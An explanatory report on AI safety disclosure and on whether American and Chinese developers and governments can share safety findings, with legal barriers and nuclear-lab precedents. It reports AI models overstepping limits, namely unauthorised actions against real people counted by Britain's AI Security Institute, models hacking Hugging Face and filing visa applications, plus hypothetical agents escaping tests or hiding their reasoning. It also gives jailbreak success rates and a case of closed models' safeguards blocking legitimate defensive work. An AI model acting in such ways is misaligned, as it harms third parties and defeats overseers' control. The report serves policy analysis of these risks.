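Outside evaluators can publish results that embarrass both companies and governments, as long as developers give them access and let them publish. Britain's AI Security Institute did so when it disclosed the unauthorised actions in its own tests. Nolan reports that it counted 19 against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it isn't clear whether the American framework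 lets developers share models with foreign governments. If it doesn't, the British institute could no longer test the best American models before release.

### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers have generally published less about safety than the leading American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety, based partly on what they disclose. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all got grades in the D range, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. But two American companies, Meta and xAI, were also in the D range.

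Outside scrutiny can change what a Chinese developer publishes. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model contained little about safety. The version that appeared in *Nature* that September, after comments from referees, included safety tests and acknowledged that people could get around the model's safeguards.

In China the public can read what AI developers have to test, but the Cyberspace Administration doesn't publish each model's results. It had listed 346 generative AI services that completed its filing process by the end of March 2025. Under a standard published in 2024, for example, a developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The tests deal mainly with political and illegal content, so they reveal little about dangers such as hacking. In the United States, developers publish many results,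 but the government keeps its own criteria secret.

Open releases partly make up for this, because anyone who downloads a model can test it. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards. The figure for the American models it tested was 8 per cent. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but others can download the same DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

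### What can stay secret

Outsiders can judge whether a safeguard works without seeing the attacks used to test it. Suppose an independent tester tries 300 attacks, chosen at random from a large secret collection, and none succeeds. The tester can publish the type of attack and the number of attempts and successes, but keep the attacks secret. Readers can then be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate for attacks of that type is below about 1 per cent (3 divided by 300). A new type of attack might still work, so the tester also needs to publish what the test did not cover.

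Cryptographers can do something similar with a complete attack. Outsiders create a new key pair and keep the private key secret, and the lab forges a signature without it. This proves that the attack works without revealing the method, but it does reveal which algorithm is weak, so the lab may have to delay the demonstration until most users have replaced that algorithm.

Governments can also keep their exact thresholds secret while publishing how many models they reviewed, how many they delayed or rejected, and what kinds of danger they found. For the June order, the most useful figures would be the reported trick's success rates against Anthropic's safeguards before and after the company changed them. Publishing both rates would show whether the new safeguards worked without teaching anyone the trick.

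## Can developers in rival countries still talk to each other about safety?

American and Chinese developers can legally discuss almost anything either has published. They would learn more from each other's unpublished work, but that is much harder to exchange, because export law blocks some of it and companies also avoid contact that the law allows. The American and Chinese governments have begun talks about AI incidents, apparently without the developers.

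### What they could tell each other

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four ways in which working with a rival on safety could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, such as how a power grid is defended, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They think rivals could cooperate most easily on common protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems, and less easily on evaluations and shared infrastructure. They base this on judgement rather than measurement, and two of the authors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists.

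Published evaluation methods are the easiest subject for rival developers to discuss, because anyone can already read the questions in a public test. Skill at running the test is more sensitive. Testers look for the instructions that bring out a model's best performance, and those instructions are just as useful for improving a product. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks.

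Incident reports can reveal security weaknesses. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test through a flaw in widely used software. A warning would help a foreign developer fix the same flaw, but it would also show how to break into every company that hadn't fixed it yet. The report might also reveal weaknesses in the first developer's own security. Developers could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, which would reveal no secrets. American agencies have already published a definition of a "control incident" that a Chinese developer could adopt or criticise.

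Safeguards against misuse are harder to discuss. A developer might have a filter that recognises requests for help with making a dangerous virus. Explaining the filter's general design would help other developers build their own, but sharing the list of blocked requests would reveal which knowledge is dangerous and perhaps how to get around the filter. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

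Failures in unreleased models are the most valuable subject for rival developers to discuss, and the most difficult. Suppose a developer finds that a new training method makes its model hide its reasoning. To warn a rival, the developer would have to reveal that the model exists and something about how it was trained. The rival might avoid the method, or it might decide that the method must work well and copy it. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, tested only each other's public models in 2025.

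### Two researchers compare results

Suppose a safety researcher at a developer in San Francisco and another at Zhipu in Beijing have each measured how often a model helps with a cyberattack. They want to find out why their results differ. They would like to exchange published test questions, a table of success rates, an unpublished method for getting past safeguards, and access to an unreleased model.

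American export rules don't cover technology that is available to the public without restrictions, such as on a website or at an open conference, so the researchers can discuss the published questions. The rules also don't cover a manuscript that its author sends to a foreign co-author in order to publish it. The two could therefore exchange drafts of a joint paper that include their success rates, as long as they really mean to publish. A success rate by itself probably isn't controlled technology anyway, since it doesn't tell anyone how to build or operate anything.

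The Entity List only restricts items that the export rules cover, so Zhipu's place on it makes no difference to the cases so far, but it does matter for the unpublished method. If the method counts as technology, the American needs a licence to send it to Zhipu, and the Commerce Department would probably refuse. Sending the same message to a Chinese developer that isn't on the list would probably need no licence, unless a specific control covered the method or the American had reason to think it would reach Chinese military intelligence.

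The riskiest request is for access to the unreleased model. The Commerce Department has withdrawn its June order against Anthropic, but a company lawyer would have to consider that officials might again treat foreign access as an export, and this time the foreign user would work for a listed company.

The Chinese researcher also has to consider Chinese law. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October exempt technology that is already public, but an unpublished method that reveals how a large model works might need a licence.

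Competition law doesn't stop competitors from comparing safety tests. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. Researchers would run a greater legal risk if they discussed launch dates, or agreed that neither company would release a model until both had fixed a problem, though a serious safety problem may require such a delay. China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology.

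Company rules also make safety exchanges harder. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever they operate. A researcher at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, therefore can't open an account and repeat tests on Claude, while an American researcher can download one of Zhipu's open models and test it without permission. American developers already have much of what an exchange would give them, so they are probably less willing to offer anything in return.

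The researchers might prefer to meet in person, perhaps in Singapore, but the one from Zhipu might need official approval to travel. They could hold a video call instead, but a researcher who needs permission to go abroad has good reason to avoid any contact with Americans that might look suspicious.

The last barrier is distrust, especially since American agencies accused Zhipu and other Chinese developers of distillation. A thorough test of a model's safeguards involves thousands of unusual requests, which the company receiving them could mistake for distillation or an attack. If the company followed the agencies' advice and subtly altered its answers, the test would be worthless, and the tester might never notice.

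| Barrier | Law or caution? | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Law | Sending some unpublished technology to China |
| Entity List | Law | Sending almost any unpublished technology to Zhipu |
| Competition law | Law for joint delays, mostly caution for test results | Agreements about when to release models |
| Bans on Chinese-owned customers | Company policy | Chinese tests of closed American models |
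| Chinese travel approval | Official control, though no published rule is known | Meetings abroad |
| Distrust over distillation | Caution | Large tests and any exchange about unreleased models |

Cautious organizations can cut off more contact than the law requires. In May 2019, soon after the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, the engineers' association IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within a week, after the department clarified that the rules allowed peer review. A developer with government contracts to protect may be slower to ask for such a clarification, because its lawyers' safest advice is to avoid all contact.

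### Meetings between scientists

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China helped convene them. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they called for research on how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Venice meeting as one between Western and Chinese academics, not developers.

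Academics have more experience with such contact than companies do. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The American think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run talks on AI and national security since 2019. These exchanges can produce shared definitions and ideas, but professors don't have the authority to show foreigners a company's unreleased model.

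American developers have taken part in some unofficial talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva the previous year. Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions represented China, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. If the report is right, these meetings connected American companies with Chinese scholars who had no frontier models of their own to discuss.

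American and Chinese developers have sometimes made the same promises. In May 2024 Zhipu joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each company agreed to publish a safety framework. Seventeen Chinese companies made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments that year. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, because each party pursues a common goal on its own. Collaboration, such as joint testing, would require the companies to work together, and no American and Chinese frontier developers have announced any.

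The international meetings of 2026 did little to bring developers from rival countries together. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral among the guests at the G7 summit in June, but no Chinese developer. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, invited organisations everywhere to pool their methods for evaluating models. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with China as the main sponsor. None of the signatories was a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

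On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei wanted countries to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. They were asking governments to create a system for exchanging warnings, although in principle they could have sent some of those warnings directly to Chinese developers.

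Another speaker, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked during the summer. He told the Council that his team first tried to use closed American models for its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used an open Chinese model. Because the model was open, a Chinese developer's work could help an American company without the two ever speaking, although an attacker could have downloaded it too.

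### The official channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

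On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they kept chip export controls out of the talks. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

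The announcement may be connected to a recent scare. According to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship before a senior analyst found the mistake. Neither government has linked this incident to the new channel, so only the timing suggests a connection. The incident does show why governments need their own channel, since contact between developers would not have prevented a boarding.

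The governments have published very little about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that they haven't said who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what a country should do after a warning. The last point matters because a technical accident could look like a deliberate attack. Huxiu adds that the two sides disagree about who should decide whether a threat is serious. Bessent has said he also expects talks about checking advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports plans to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing models, which is close to what safety researchers at the developers would discuss.

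Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

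Developers don't appear to take part in the official dialogue, which Bessent and He lead. No public account names a company representative as a participant. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, expected Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to attend the state dinner for Xi in September. Executives could lobby there, but a state dinner isn't a setting for comparing test results.

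The absence of developers from the new channel is a practical problem. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres exchange notifications day and night about matters such as missile launches. They work because each government knows what its own forces are doing. Private companies control frontier AI, however, and some of this year's hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Anthropic, for example, took about four months to discover the first of its model's real visa applications, so an official hotline would have carried no report of it during that time.

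### The nuclear laboratories

The strongest precedent for technical contact between rivals comes from nuclear weapons laboratories. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Their governments had arranged this Joint Verification Experiment because they disagreed about how to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The treaty came into force in 1990. Weapons scientists from the two countries also got to know each other through the experiment.

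As the Soviet Union fell apart in late 1991, American officials worried that unpaid Russian scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, or that someone would steal plutonium or enriched uranium. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested asking the Russian scientists what they needed. In February 1992 the heads of Russia's two weapons design laboratories visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. Later that month Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, flew to Sarov, a closed city that the Soviet government had left off its maps.

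Researchers from Los Alamos and Sarov began with basic physics, where they had less to hide. In 1993 they ran joint experiments that used explosives to produce extremely strong magnetic fields. The personal trust they built helped when they turned to the more urgent job of protecting nuclear material.

The American and Russian governments signed an agreement on securing nuclear material in 1993, but progress was slow, partly because Russian officials didn't want Americans inside sensitive sites. In 1994 the US Energy Department allowed its laboratories to work directly with Russian ones. By the end of the year, the laboratories had improved security at a building in Moscow's Kurchatov Institute that held highly enriched uranium. Larger American programmes later paid for better protection at dozens of Russian sites. Nobody is known to have built a bomb from stolen Russian material, although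 the exchanges are only one possible reason.

Contact shrank as relations between the governments worsened. In the 2000s Russia's security services made visits to the closed cities harder. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Energy Department suspended much of its work with Russian laboratories. Late that year Russian officials told the Americans they would refuse most further help with nuclear security. In October 2016 the Russian government suspended a 2013 agreement on joint nuclear research, one of the last legal frameworks for contact between the laboratories.

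All of these laboratories worked for their governments, so state control did not rule out contact. It may even have made some things easier, because a director could commit staff and equipment once a minister had agreed. But the scientists depended on political permission, and when it ended, they couldn't continue the work on personal trust alone.

Hecker and his colleagues also had advantages that AI developers lack. The Russians badly needed money, the Americans were willing to pay, and neither side was trying to take the other's customers. The 1988 experiment is therefore a better guide to AI than the exchanges of the 1990s. In 1988 the two countries were still rivals, and their scientists had a narrow technical task, roughly equal access and approval from their national leaders.

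Scientists kept up some contact even during the worst years of the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides as private individuals. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested that sealed, automatic earthquake detectors could help monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy. But only governments could make a treaty, and the two leaders couldn't agree on how many inspections a full ban would need, so the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

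### Who can keep a promise?

People who worry about state control argue that it will cut off direct contact between developers in rival countries. Evidence from China partly supports this, because researchers who need permission to travel are less free to meet foreign colleagues. Security clearances, which American officials are considering for some cryptography work, could have a similar effect, because holders usually have to report close or continuing contact with foreigners. If officials extended such rules to research on unreleased models, the most important safety findings would be the hardest to share.

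A state channel can't fully replace direct contact between developers. A warning from an American developer would have to pass from the company to an American agency, then to a Chinese agency, and then to a Chinese developer. Including the company managers' initial decision to report at all, four decisions would have to go the right way. If each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, to use an invented figure, only about 41 per cent of warnings would arrive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Officials might do better in an emergency, but technical details could also get lost along the way.

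The opposing view is that only governments can make promises that hold. Competition led Anthropic to drop its own promise to pause. A private agreement between Anthropic and DeepSeek to delay their next models would be even weaker. It might break competition law, neither company could inspect the other's data centres, and it wouldn't bind OpenAI or Alibaba. Governments can bind all the companies in their territory and can agree to inspections.

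But a government can only promise what it can make its companies do. Under the voluntary American framework, officials can't guarantee that every developer will report a serious incident. Al-Sayed argues that a hotline is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Chinese officials have stronger powers over their developers, but foreigners have few ways to check how officials use them. So some forms of state control, especially reporting duties and inspections, could make an agreement between the countries more believable, though travel bans and secrecy would not.

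The two views are mostly about different tasks. Researchers need direct contact to find out why two tests gave different results, whereas a joint promise to delay a dangerous model needs government support. Governments can also approve certain kinds of contact in advance, so researchers don't have to ask each time. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

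American export law already allows some safety warnings to a restricted company. When the Commerce Department ended a temporary licence for dealings with Huawei in August 2020, it permanently kept the part that lets companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment if this is critical to keeping existing networks safe. A similar exception for Zhipu would let an American developer warn it about a dangerous failure without first applying for a licence that officials would probably refuse. The Chinese government could likewise let its researchers reply.
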